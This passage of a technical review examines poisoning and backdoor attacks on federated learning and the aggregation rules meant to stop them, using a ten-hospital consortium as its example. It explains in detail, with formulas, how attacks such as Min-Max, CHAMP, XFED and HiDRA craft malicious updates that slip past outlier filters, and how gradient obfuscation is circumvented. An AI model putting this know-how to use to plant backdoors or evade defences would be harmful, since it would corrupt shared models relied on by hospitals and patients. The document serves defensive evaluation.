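Fang and colleagues (2020) designed separate attacks for particular aggregation rules. Against Krum, the attacker starts from an honest update and moves it a distance λ in a harmful direction, searching for a large λ at which Krum still selects the result. Any other attackers send nearly identical updates, so that this update has close neighbours. Against the trimmed mean, the attackers send values three to four standard deviations below the mean if honest training would increase the weight, and above it if honest training would decrease the weight. Even if the rule discards these values, the result can be wrong because the rule also discards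 honest values at the other end. For example, if nine honest hospitals send the values 1 to 9, their mean is 5. If an attacker sends 10, the server drops the 10 and the honest 1, and the remaining values average 5.5. Sending 1,000 would have the same effect.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) removed the need to know the rule. In their Min-Max attack, the attacker moves its update x as far as possible in a harmful direction while keeping

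maxⱼ ‖x − xⱼ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

where xᵢ and xⱼ are honest updates. No honest hospital is then further from the attacker than the two most distant honest hospitals are from each other. With honest values of −2, 0, 2 and 4, the largest distance is 6, so an attacker pushing downwards can go to −2. This is the copycat example from the previous section.

Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances instead:

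Σⱼ ‖x − xⱼ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

For n honest updates with mean x̄, the left-hand side equals n · ‖x − x̄‖² plus a constant that doesn't depend on x. The same holds for each sum on the right, so the condition simplifies to

‖x − x̄‖ ≤ maxᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖

The attacker's update may lie as far from the honest mean as the farthest honest hospital's update. If a cancer centre's update lies five times as far from the mean as any other, the attacker's update may lie five times as far away as it could without the centre, ignoring the centre's effect on the mean.

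| Attack | What the attacker maximises or chooses | What it must know |
|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | A shift of z standard deviations in every entry | The mean and spread of honest updates |
| Fang, against Krum | The largest shift that Krum still selects | The rule, and enough updates to simulate it |
| Fang, against the trimmed mean | Values three to four standard deviations on the harmful side | The rule, and the mean and spread of honest updates |
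| Min-Max | The largest shift within the greatest distance between honest updates | The honest updates, but not the rule |
| Min-Sum | The largest shift within the greatest sum of squared distances | The honest updates, but not the rule |

Attackers who cannot see other participants' updates can estimate these quantities from the honest updates that their own compromised clients would have sent. That works with 20 compromised clients but not with one, because a single update has no spread. A lone dishonest hospital could train several models on different parts of its own data, but the spread among them would reflect differences between its own patients rather than between hospitals. More recent attacks use the shared model, which every participant receives.

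### Feedback from the shared model

*Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) describes CHAMP, a backdoor attack by a participant that sees neither the aggregation rule nor the other participants' updates. After each round, the attacker checks whether the new shared model has absorbed any of its poison and uses the result to adjust its next update.

To make this check, the attacker trains six reference models on its own data. In three of them, it adds the trigger to 30%, 20% or 10% of the images of one class, and it leaves the other three clean. It then trains a classifier to tell the outputs of poisoned models from those of clean ones, and applies the classifier to the shared model's outputs on triggered images. The share that the classifier flags as poisoned is v. The attacker trains its next update to minimise

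poisoning loss + α · distance from the shared model

where α is 1 minus the average of v over the last few rounds. If v has averaged 0.2, α is 0.8 and the attacker concentrates on staying close to the shared model. If v has averaged 0.9, α falls to 0.1 and the attacker concentrates on the backdoor. The attacker could simply measure how often the trigger works, but McGaughey and colleagues found that this signal rises too late. An attacker relying on it kept camouflaging its updates even after the server had begun to accept them.

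The CHAMP experiments used ten clients, one of them malicious, and all ten took part in every round. The trigger was a white 3 × 3 pixel square. The table compares the attack success rate (ASR) of ordinary data poisoning, a static attack, with that of CHAMP.

| Rule | Fashion-MNIST, static | Fashion-MNIST, CHAMP | CIFAR-10, static | CIFAR-10, CHAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.1% | 100% |
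| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 99.2% | 1.4% | 83.0% |
| Bulyan (Multi-Krum, then a trimmed mean) | 0% | 96.1% | 0.8% | 82.1% |
| AlignIns (keeps updates with similar directions) | 0.2% | 98.4% | 2.5% | 33.6% |
| RLR (scales down updates that disagree with the majority) | 29.9% | 99.8% | 26.2% | 97.4% |
| Median | 24.3% | 20.4% | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 28.4% | 26.2% | 23.1% | 37.4% |
| Geometric median | 99.8% | 98.0% | 43.4% | 45.7% |
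| FoolsGold (scales down updates that resemble one another) | 98.8% | 98.6% | 47.0% | 47.5% |

McGaughey and colleagues report an average ASR increase of 47.07% without saying whether they mean percentage points, but their results show that they do. Over the 18 combinations of rule and dataset, the average ASR rose from 24.9% to 71.8%, a gain of 46.9 points, or about 189% in relative terms.

CHAMP gained about 82 points on average against the first five rules in the table, but only 2.5 against the other four. The five rules it defeated included the four that looked best under the static attack. Krum did worse than no defence on CIFAR-10, where ordinary poisoning of a plain average reached an ASR of 50.6%. With ten hospitals, a plain average gives each one a tenth of the influence, but Krum returns a single hospital's update, so an attacker who gets selected controls the whole result.

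The figures somewhat overstate the attack's strength, because McGaughey and colleagues tried three distance measures and mostly reported the most successful one for each rule. An attacker who doesn't know the rule has to choose a measure in advance. With cosine similarity, the ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed below 4% against Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan. With Huber loss, which they recommend when the rule is unknown, the average gain across the nine rules on CIFAR-10 was 38 points instead of 43.

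The data were IID, which probably made the attack harder because honest updates then resemble one another closely. Malicious updates would be easier to hide among hospitals with differing data, but an attacker with unusual patients might also have less informative reference models. The experiments didn't test either effect.

### Attackers who never communicate

Attackers who send coordinated updates usually have to exchange information, which costs effort and risks detection. Mouri and colleagues designed XFED for compromised clients that act alone. Each one trains normally to obtain weights w, then sends

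w − μ · w/‖w‖

which pulls all the weights slightly towards zero. To choose μ, the attacker looks at how much each weight of the shared model has changed from round to round. If a weight changed by 0.02, 0.03, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the median change is 0.02 and the median distance from that median is 0.01. The attacker adds four times the second number to the first, which gives 0.06, and does the same for every weight. μ is the length of the resulting list of numbers. The attacker thus treats the shared model's past movements as a guide to how far an individual update can stray.

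The formula also suggests why the attackers don't need to communicate. All clients start each round from the same weights and end it with similar ones, so the direction towards zero is nearly the same for every attacker.

Mouri and colleagues compromised 20% of the clients and measured the drop in accuracy in percentage points. Their datasets were IID by default except HAR, which contains phone movement data from 30 people, each treated as one client. The other dataset in the table, Purchase, contains shopping records.

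| Rule | HAR, 30 clients | Purchase, 100 clients, all in every round | Purchase, 10,000 clients, a sample in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 60.1 | 67.5 | 70.7 |
| Median | 12.2 | 36.3 | 44.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.5 | 43.4 | 61.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 10.5 | 17.5 | 40.2 |
| FLAME (filters out distant updates) | 56.2 | 52.9 | 71.0 |
| FoolsGold | 6.8 | 56.0 | 10.6 |
| FLTrust | 1.8 | 8.8 | 2.9 |

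On the Purchase dataset, most rules did better in the cross-silo setting than in the cross-device one, but FLTrust and FoolsGold did worse. The pattern also varied by dataset, and on the handwritten-character dataset EMNIST, Multi-Krum lost 21.7 points in the cross-silo setting and 15.6 in the cross-device one. A consortium therefore can't assume that a rule tested on thousands of phones will perform similarly among a few institutions, and even the cross-silo tests had at least 30 clients.

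FLTrust gave the most consistent protection because the server compares every update with one computed from its own clean data, called the root dataset. In these tests, the root dataset contained 100 examples spread evenly over the classes. When Mouri and colleagues made it uneven on Purchase, raising its bias from 0.1 to 0.7, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9%. This supports the concern about a consortium that takes its root data from one or two members. Mouri and colleagues also argue that collecting such data at the server violates a basic principle of federated learning, though hospitals might be able to use a public dataset or records from patients who have consented.

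Mouri and colleagues recommend Multi-Krum for groups without a root dataset and with fewer than 20% attackers, but CHAMP installed a backdoor through it with only 10% attackers. The two findings are compatible because a rule can prevent the general damage that XFED is designed to cause and still admit a backdoor like CHAMP's, which leaves accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged.

### Treating close agreement as suspicious

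Several of these attacks succeed because colluding updates support one another. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, therefore propose a rule that penalises updates for being too similar as well as too different. Each client gets the score

(1 / sum of squared distances to its middle neighbours) · (σ / ‖μ‖)

With ten clients and three possible attackers, the middle neighbours are the third to the sixth nearest. Ignoring the two nearest prevents three colluders from raising one another's scores. σ and μ are the standard deviation and the mean of the client's own update and those of its two nearest neighbours. The server discards the three lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest, using the scores as weights. If three attackers send identical updates, σ is zero for each of them, so the server discards all three.

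Ergisi and colleagues tested the rule with 10 to 100 clients, of which 10% to 30% were malicious. They divided each class of the CIFAR-10 data among the clients as in the ten-hospital example, with a strong skew (α = 0.1). They report that the rule kept the model useful in settings where established rules failed, and had the best worst-case accuracy in the others. The attackers in their threat model know the rule and every honest update.

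An attacker with that knowledge could use the penalty to exclude an honest hospital. Suppose two attackers copy the cancer centre's update exactly. The cancer centre's nearest neighbours are then its two copies, so its σ is zero and the server discards all three updates. The attackers lose their influence in that round, but they also remove the only hospital with many tumours. They can repeat this as long as they see the cancer centre's update in time to copy it.

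The formula also fails when the number of possible attackers is set to one. Each client's group then contains only its own update, so σ is zero and every client scores zero. A consortium that wants protection against one dishonest member would have to set the number to two, and the server would then discard two updates in every round.

### The attack on high-dimensional averages

Like RandEigen, some earlier rules filtered outliers along the direction of greatest variation and had proven error limits that do not grow with the number of weights (d). Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, found that the software for these earlier rules did not match the proofs.

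Finding the direction of greatest variation by the usual method requires a table of d × d numbers, or a trillion for a model with a million weights, and the computing time grows with d³. Practical versions therefore cut each update into chunks of, say, 1,000 entries and filter each chunk separately. Choudhary and colleagues' attack, HiDRA, adds nearly the largest shift that the filter tolerates to every chunk. If that shift has length b, the total over all the chunks is

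b · √(d/1,000)

For a model with 11 million weights, HiDRA's total shift is about 105 times what the filter would allow in one chunk. With 20% of the updates corrupted, HiDRA reduced accuracy from over 80% to below 10% in several experiments, while earlier attacks reduced it by less than five percentage points. HiDRA assumes that the attacker knows the aggregation rule and the variance of the honest updates.

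RandEigen, the rule that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2025, compresses each update instead of splitting it into chunks. It multiplies the update by a random matrix, which reduces it to one or two thousand numbers while approximately preserving distances between updates. It then finds the direction of greatest variation in the compressed updates, so the computing time grows only slightly faster than the size of the updates. Earlier rules stopped filtering at a fixed variance threshold, but RandEigen stops when another pass hardly changes the largest variance, so an attacker can't place its updates just below a known limit.

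On MNIST, with 20 attackers among 100 clients, the HiDRA attack reduced two earlier aggregation rules to about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. RandEigen kept 93.4%, compared with 94.5% without an attack. Lee and colleagues attribute part of this success to HiDRA overfitting to the earlier rules' fixed threshold. The experiment was therefore closer to a static test of RandEigen, and an attacker who targeted its actual stopping condition might do better.

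The proof applies to any attacker, but its limit is loose. With a share ε of corrupted updates, at most one-twelfth, the expected error is at most

√20 · (2/ε + 2)

times the largest standard deviation of the honest updates in any direction. At ε = 1/12, this is 116 standard deviations. At ε = 1%, it is about 900, so the guarantee becomes weaker as the attackers become fewer, which presumably reflects the method of proof rather than the rule. Lee and colleagues also caution that an attack might achieve its goal without biasing any single update much. The backdoor attacks that they tested produced outliers, unlike CHAMP, which is designed to avoid doing so.

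With ten hospitals, the server can avoid the computational problem. The filter needs only each update's position along the direction of greatest variation, which the server can calculate exactly from a 10 × 10 table of dot products between the updates. For 11 million weights, filling the table takes about 600 million multiplications, or seconds on an ordinary computer, so the server has no reason to use chunks. The attacker can still use up the undivided filter's tolerance, as Choudhary and colleagues showed in low dimensions, but can no longer exploit a separate tolerance in every chunk.

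### How many attackers are realistic

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2022) argues that much of this research exaggerates the danger. According to Mouri and colleagues, the paper considers coordinated attacks impractical because they are expensive and risk detection, and concludes that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. Researchers commonly assume that 20% of clients are malicious, which would mean 200,000 compromised devices in a system with a million phones.

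In a consortium of ten institutions, the smallest possible attack compromises 10% of the clients. When McGaughey and colleagues tested plain averaging with one malicious client in ten, ordinary data poisoning with no adaptation reached an attack success rate of 99.2% on Fashion-MNIST and 50.6% on CIFAR-10. The case for plain averaging therefore doesn't apply to a group of this size.

The objection is stronger against tests with two or three attackers among ten clients. Mouri and colleagues call collusion unrealistic in cross-silo systems because the attacker would have to breach several well-defended organisations. But XFED also needs several compromised clients, so the same argument applies to their own cross-silo experiments. They suggest that malware or a tampered software update could infect many clients without further coordination. If all ten hospitals in a consortium ran the same training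 software, one tampered release could reach every one of them, and no rule that relies on an honest majority would help.

The attackers may therefore be a single hospital or nearly all of them. Robust aggregation is useful in the first case. In the second, the hospitals need to check the software itself, for example by having more than one member review and sign each release.

### Voting among separately trained models

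A consortium can get a guarantee against one dishonest member without assuming that honest updates look alike. The ten hospitals form five fixed pairs, and each pair trains its own model without updates from the other pairs. The five models vote on how to classify each scan.

Suppose four models vote for "benign" and one for "malignant". A dishonest hospital can corrupt only its own pair's model, so it can change at most one vote. If it turns a "benign" vote into a "malignant" one, the result is 3 to 2 and the answer stays the same. Two dishonest hospitals in different pairs can change two votes and make it 2 to 3. In general, m dishonest hospitals cannot change the answer if

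votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2m

A 4-to-1 vote therefore certifies the answer against one attacker, and a unanimous vote certifies it against two, but a 3-to-2 vote does not certify it against any. The argument holds for any attack, because the attacker cannot influence the other pairs' models. Unlike the theorems in the previous section, it holds however much the hospitals' data differ.

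The certificate applies to one answer at a time, so its value depends on how many scans produce a large enough vote margin. Using more groups protects against more attackers but leaves less data for each model. If ten hospitals each form their own group, four attackers cannot overturn a unanimous vote, but the hospitals are no longer training together.

The certificate also does not guarantee that the answer is correct. At α = 0.1, one or two hospitals often hold most of the scans of a given diagnosis. If two such hospitals are in the same pair, that pair's model may be the only one that has learned to recognise the diagnosis, and the other four models will outvote it. The patient then receives a wrong answer by 4 votes to 1, with a certificate that no single dishonest hospital could have changed it. Grouping the hospitals so that each rare diagnosis appears in at least three pairs would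 help, but only if at least three hospitals have enough cases.

The pairs also reduce privacy, because each hospital can work out its partner's update. The guarantee covers only dishonesty during training. Someone who alters the scan can cause errors in several models at once, since all five receive the same image.

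## Class-aware gradient masking, a defence examined

Robust rules that look for outliers may penalise an honest cancer centre. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, make the same criticism of many backdoor defences, whose central assumption holds only for IID data. Arazzi, Cihangiroglu and Nocera (2025), in *Privacy Preserving and Robust Aggregation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Non-IID Settings*, propose a method in which the server tests each hospital's model on validation data held by the server, without comparing the hospitals. It uses the results to decide which weights to keep at full strength.

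The masks in class-aware gradient masking are lists of multipliers. The method is presented as private, more accurate than existing methods on non-IID data, and resistant to both backdoors and attacks that stop the model from learning.

### What the server does

In each round, hospital i trains the shared model and sends its weights wᵢ to the server. The server, which needs validation examples of every class, then performs five steps.

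1. It measures the model's accuracy on each class separately and assigns the hospital the class with the highest accuracy.
2. It computes the gradient of the model's error on the validation examples of that class.
3. It ranks the entries of this gradient by size, gives the largest share p of them a multiplier of 1, and gives the rest a smaller multiplier γ.
4. It smooths the result over rounds: Mᵢ = (1 − β) · new mask + β · previous mask.
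5. It multiplies each model by its mask, entry by entry, and averages:

w′ = Σᵢ ωᵢ · (Mᵢ ⊙ wᵢ) / Σᵢ ωᵢ

Here ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and the importance weight ωᵢ is the sum of the entries in Mᵢ. Arazzi and colleagues set p = 0.5, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.4.

Suppose a model has four weights, (0.8, −0.3, 0.5, 0.1), and their gradients on the assigned class are 0.02, 0.30, 0.01 and 0.12. The second and fourth gradients are the largest, so the new mask is (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1). If the previous mask was (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5), smoothing gives (0.7, 1, 0.5, 0.8), and the masked weights are (0.56, −0.3, 0.25, 0.08).

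The method treats a large gradient as a sign that a weight is important, which is questionable. A gradient measures how the error responds to a tiny change in a weight, but the mask may halve the weight. In a well-trained model, all the gradients are close to zero, including those of weights the model cannot do without. Choosing the class on which the model does best makes such small gradients more likely.

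The class scores also favour models that overuse one label. A model that labels every picture a ship gets all the ships right, so the server treats it as a specialist in ships.

### Equal weights and smaller models

Arazzi and colleagues say that the importance weights give more influence to hospitals that contribute more relevant updates. Their printed equations imply otherwise. In a model with d weights, every new mask has pd entries equal to 1 and (1 − p)d entries equal to γ, so its sum is

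d · (p + γ(1 − p))

At p = γ = 0.5, this is 0.75d for every hospital. Smoothing mixes two masks that have the same sum, so it doesn't change the total. (Both masks in the four-weight example add up to 3, and so does the smoothed one.) As long as every hospital starts with the same mask, or with masks that have the same sum, ωᵢ is therefore the same for all of them and cancels out:

w′ = (1/N) · Σᵢ Mᵢ ⊙ wᵢ

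where N is the number of hospitals. The method is then a plain unweighted average of masked models.

The code may differ from the equations, because the pseudocode lists a gradient threshold as an input as well as p. If everyone used the same fixed threshold, some masks would keep more weights than others. Even then, every sum would lie between 0.5d and d, so no hospital's importance weight could be more than twice another's. Many tied gradients could also make the sums differ.

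The rule also shrinks the average, because it divides by the total of the importance weights without accounting for the multipliers applied to each entry. If all ten hospitals send 0.2 for a model weight and half of them have a multiplier of 0.5 there, the new model gets 0.15 instead of 0.2. The rule therefore cannot satisfy the EPFL group's definition of robustness for any κ, because that definition requires a server that receives identical models to return exactly that model.

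A more serious security problem is that nothing limits how far one hospital can move the shared model. A multiplier never falls below γ, so with ten hospitals at least a twentieth of what each hospital sends enters the average. An attacker who adds 4 to a weight moves that weight in the shared model by 0.2 to 0.4, whatever the mask, and adding 400 moves it a hundred times as far. The server's validation tests would probably reveal that such a model was useless, but the method as described in the text uses those tests only to choose a class and never rejects a model.

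### Accuracy without an attacker

Arazzi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights with ten clients. In each of 100 rounds, every client made ten passes over its own data. They compared the method with federated averaging, a plain average that ignores dataset sizes, and three methods designed for non-IID data: FedProx, FedNova and SCAFFOLD. The table leaves out those three, whose accuracy was within about two percentage points of federated averaging.

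| Dataset | α | Unweighted average | Federated averaging | Class-aware masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 51.6% | 52.44% | 60.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 56.9% | 59.79% | 66.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 60.6% | 61.44% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 27.63% | 26.48% | 29.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 28.78% | 28.91% | 35.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 29.62% | 30.0% | 36.52% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.125 | 80.43% | 79.51% | 78.21% |
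| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 87.83% | 88.14% | 89.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | 88.5% | 88.43% | 89.72% |

Masking gave the highest accuracy in eight of the nine settings. In the ninth, Fashion-MNIST at α = 0.125, it did worse than four of the five alternatives. The reported 14.85% improvement for CIFAR-10 at α = 0.125 is relative; accuracy rose by 7.8 percentage points. The paper gives one figure for each setting, without any spread over repeated runs.

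Class-aware selection is only one possible explanation for the large gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because shrinking a model can improve it by itself. *Revisiting Weighted Aggregation in Federated Learning with Neural Networks* (2023) reports the effect of multiplying the whole averaged model by a constant. On CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data, a factor of 0.93 raised a small network's accuracy from 65.53% to 70.16%, and a factor of 0.97 raised AlexNet's from 74.16% to 75.54%. *FedLWS* (2025) also found that one shrinking factor for the whole model improved federated averaging, although a separate factor for each layer worked better. The factors of 0.93 and 0.97 are much milder than the average multiplier of 0.75 that masking implies, so the comparison only suggests that shrinking may explain part of the gains.

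The server's validation data may also have helped, since none of the competing methods had any. The caption to the method diagram calls these data the server's "test set". If the same images were used to choose the masks and to measure the final accuracy, the reported figures would be slightly too high.

### One attacker and three attackers

For the backdoor tests, Arazzi and colleagues used a distributed attack, in which malicious clients train on images with different small triggers. Each put triggers in 20% of its data. The table gives accuracy on clean images followed by the ASR, both in per cent.

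| Dataset | α | One attacker, federated averaging | One attacker, masking | Three attackers, federated averaging | Three attackers, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 47.6 / 36.73 | 35.17 / 12.63 | 49.28 / 84.79 | 11.67 / 99.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 53.78 / 36.93 | 53.48 / 7.77 | 55.05 / 77.29 | 16.98 / 98.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 56.45 / 36.98 | 59.62 / 11.27 | 57.21 / 87.01 | 32.28 / 89.75 |
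| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | – | – | 21.53 / 49.94 | 1.02 / 99.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | – | – | 25.10 / 42.00 | 1.18 / 99.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | – | – | 29.78 / 75.43 | 1.04 / 99.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.125 | 76.35 / 37.15 | 44.55 / 4.54 | 72.84 / 91.73 | 10.34 / 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 87.03 / 71.84 | 80.82 / 10.5 | 85.40 / 99.53 | 20.68 / 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | 87.35 / 57.68 | 81.07 / 11.71 | 86.57 / 98.00 | 44.81 / 99.94 |

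(They left out CIFAR-100 with one attacker because the attack failed against every method.)

The best evidence for the method comes from CIFAR-10 with one attacker at α = 0.3, where masking reduced the ASR from 36.93% to 7.77% at almost the same accuracy. Even a model without a backdoor would mistakenly give the target label to about 5% of images if its errors at this accuracy were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, so the backdoor hardly worked after masking. A plausible explanation is that a weight that matters only when the trigger is present will tend to have a small gradient on clean validation images, so the server halves it.

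Masking and federated averaging had similar accuracy under attack, but masking lost more accuracy to the attack. Before the attack, the masked model was 6.6 percentage points more accurate; it then lost 12.9 points, while federated averaging lost 6.0. Masking lost more in all six settings with one attacker, and its loss was greatest where the clients differed most. At α = 0.125, it lost 25.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 33.7 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 4.8 and 3.2 for federated averaging.

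With three attackers, the shared model collapsed. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.125, accuracy fell to 11.67% while the attack success rate reached 99.98%. Arazzi and colleagues argue that the attack fails in such cases because a backdoor is useful only if the model otherwise works, and that the loss of accuracy makes the attack detectable.

But a model that gives every image the target label would produce almost the same figures. On ten equally common classes, it would have an accuracy of 10% and an ASR of 100%, and on 100 classes its accuracy would be 1%. Five of the nine masked models come within two percentage points of that pattern, including all three on CIFAR-100. In those cases the ASR may not measure the trigger's effect at all. This is partly because of how ASR is defined, and other researchers use much the same definition. For example, *FedBAP* (2025) counts the share of triggered images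 that receive the target label, averaged over the last 20 rounds, so a model that always predicts that label would score 100%.

This explanation doesn't fit every row. On Fashion-MNIST at α = 0.5, the masked model classified 44.81% of clean images correctly. The target class can account for at most ten of those percentage points, so the model must have classified at least about 39% of the images from the other classes correctly. With the trigger, nearly all images received the target label, so the backdoor worked even though the model was badly damaged.

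Arazzi and colleagues explain the collapse differently. Early in training, they say, the mask keeps the large gradients of honest learning and separates them from the backdoor. Once learning levels off, those gradients shrink, so backdoor gradients enter the top half and accumulate over the rounds. The accuracy curves for CIFAR-10 at α = 0.3 fit this timing, because the ASR stayed low until learning levelled off. But the server computes the gradients for the mask on its own validation images, which presumably contain no triggers. The ranking is also relative, so it changes only if some gradients shrink more than others. Arazzi and colleagues do not report which weights the masks kept before and after the collapse.

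The server might well notice the damage, since it holds validation data, but it would still have to find out which three of the ten hospitals caused it and recover a good model. Arazzi and colleagues suggest stopping training early, watching for unusual drops in accuracy, or removing participants whose updates do disproportionate harm, but they tested none of these. Even if the server detected the attack, the three hospitals would have succeeded if their aim was to stop the consortium from getting a useful model.

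The paper's claims about security conflict. The introduction describes a mechanism that "by design defends against backdoor attacks", but the discussion of the experiments calls the method "not explicitly designed as a defense mechanism". The second description fits the evidence better, because masking weakened one static backdoor and nothing in the equations guarantees that it will weaken another.

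### Random labels

In the other attack, just under half of the clients gave random labels to 40% of their data. Arazzi and colleagues' limit on the number of attackers implies four when there are ten clients. They report each method's final accuracy as a difference from federated averaging under the same attack.

| Dataset | α = 0.125 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +4.43 | +8.00 | +15.18 |
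| CIFAR-100 | +7.70 | +8.11 | +6.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −2.95 | +4.05 | +3.95 |

Masking again came first in eight of the nine settings, but it was already ahead before the attack. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.125, the attack narrowed its lead, so training on random labels harmed masking more than it harmed federated averaging. At α = 0.5, the lead grew considerably, which suggests real resistance in that setting. Without the accuracies themselves, we cannot tell how much the attack damaged either method.

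Random labels are also a mild test, because they push the model in many directions that partly cancel out, and the attackers don't use what they know about honest updates. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* reports that classic attacks such as A Little Is Enough become much stronger when the attacker adjusts them to the variation among non-IID clients, and often do more harm than Min-Max and Min-Sum. Masking has not been tested against any of these attacks.

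### What the server still learns

The privacy claim concerns dataset sizes, which Arazzi and colleagues warn may reveal the scale of a hospital's operations. Their server doesn't need these sizes, but unweighted averaging doesn't need them either. It was one of their baselines and was at most 2.9 percentage points less accurate than federated averaging.

The server still receives every hospital's complete model in every round and applies the masks afterwards, so the masks cannot hide anything from it. An honest-but-curious server can try to reconstruct records from the unmasked models, and Arazzi and colleagues ran no gradient inversion attack to test this. Inversion may be difficult in their setting because a client with 5,000 images takes nearly 800 local steps per round, but federated averaging with the same training would offer that protection without the masks.

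The method also gives the server new information about the hospitals. To choose a class for each hospital, the server measures how well that hospital's model recognises every class, and these measurements would probably identify a cancer centre at once. *BoBa* (2024) deliberately uses this kind of inference, estimating clients' data distributions to detect backdoors.

Class-aware masking requires the server to test each model separately, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. Secure aggregation can hide both the hospitals' models and their dataset sizes, if the hospitals sum their example counts in the same way as their updates. A consortium that switched to class-aware masking would keep its dataset sizes private but expose every model to the server. Arazzi and colleagues reject cryptographic methods as too demanding for many cross-silo groups, although ten hospitals with permanent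 connections are the easiest case for such methods.

The server's validation data raise the same privacy objection as FLTrust's root dataset. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, also makes this objection. In this defence, the server needs examples of every diagnosis, including rare ones.

Computing time is a minor concern by comparison. Masking took 6.45 seconds per round on a high-end graphics card, about 43 times as long as the 0.151 seconds for federated averaging. Arazzi and colleagues suggest that sampling clients would reduce this time. Sampling would help little in a consortium whose members all take part in every round, but such a group can easily wait six seconds.

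### Experiments that would settle the question

The paper appears to have no independent replication or direct follow-up. An online bibliography of the second author, Mert Cihangiroglu, lists it only as a preprint from March 2025, and the University of Pavia's record of Cihangiroglu's publications does not include it.

Finding the source of the clean gain would take fairly little work. An experimenter could train one model with the full method, one with random masks that keep half the weights, and one with a plain average multiplied by 0.75. If all three improved equally, class awareness would have contributed nothing. A fourth version could divide each entry by the sum of its multipliers to remove the shrinkage but keep the selection. Each version needs several runs with different divisions of the data, and final accuracy must be measured on images that the server never used for its masks.

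The missing figure for the collapse is the share of clean images from other classes that the model labels as the target class. A rise from 98% to 100% when the trigger is added would mean that the trigger has almost no effect, while a rise from 5% to 100% would mean that the model has a working backdoor. Recording this share in every round, along with the class the server assigns to each malicious client, would also test the explanation based on accumulating gradients.

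The backdoor comparison included no robust aggregation rule, so it shows only that masking can beat methods not designed to resist attacks. FLAME, which filters out distant updates, would be a harder baseline to beat. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested a new defence against the same type of distributed backdoor on CIFAR-10 and reported an ASR only 2.36% lower than FLAME's, which suggests that FLAME already blocked most of the attack. But FLAME can fail when the data are uneven. *MARS* (2025) tested it against a stronger attack, 3DFed, and reported a defence score of 86.09% on nearly IID data and only about 30% on non-IID data. Any comparison should therefore vary both the attack and α.

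FLTrust would be the fairest baseline, because it also has clean data at the server. Another is *SkyMask* (Yan and colleagues), in which the server trains its masks on a small clean dataset to distinguish honest updates from malicious ones. The paper reports success with up to 80% malicious clients. The results should also include any harm to honest participants. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its defence wrongly flags honest clients less than 10% of the time, compared with 31–32% for the closest rival of similar effectiveness. Class-aware masking excludes nobody, so the equivalent measure would be the shared model's accuracy on each hospital's own patients.

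An adaptive test could begin with a single hospital that enlarges its update ten to twenty times to offset both the averaging and the mask. Arazzi and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this kind, model replacement, in their literature review but did not try it. A more careful attacker could train its backdoor to use weights with large gradients on clean images, because the server would leave those weights at full strength. It could also behave honestly until learning levels off, which is when the reported backdoor began to take effect.

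A privacy test would run attacks on the models as the server receives them. It would include the most vulnerable clients and training with few local steps, as well as the usual settings. In the first round, the results should match those for federated averaging from the same starting model, since the server hasn't yet applied a mask. Later rounds could differ, but only because masking changes the shared model that the hospitals start from.

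## Hidden gradients against adversarial examples, and the tests that expose them

Much of what researchers know about testing defences comes from work on adversarial examples, where many defences looked strong until somebody redesigned the attack. To alter an input x so that the model errs, attackers often use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

x ← P(x + s · sign(∇ₓL))

Here ∇ₓL measures how the model's error changes with each pixel, s is the step size, and P pulls back any pixel that has changed by more than a permitted amount. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a common limit is 0.031, which is too small a change for a person to notice. This attack needs the gradient for the input, not the gradients for the model's weights that an update contains.

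*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) takes the term "gradient masking" from a 2017 paper by Papernot and colleagues. Athalye and colleagues studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and found three ways these defences hide the gradient.

### Three ways to hide a gradient

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step with no slope. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the model sees it. Pixels of 0.74 and 0.741 both become 0.7, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising the pixel to 0.76 makes it round to 0.8, which may be enough to change the diagnosis.

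To get round this, the attacker runs the model with the rounding in place but computes the gradient as if rounding left the pixel unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but usually points in a useful direction, so the attack still succeeds, though it takes more steps. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. They found that using the approximation when running the model forwards as well worked much less well, or not at all.

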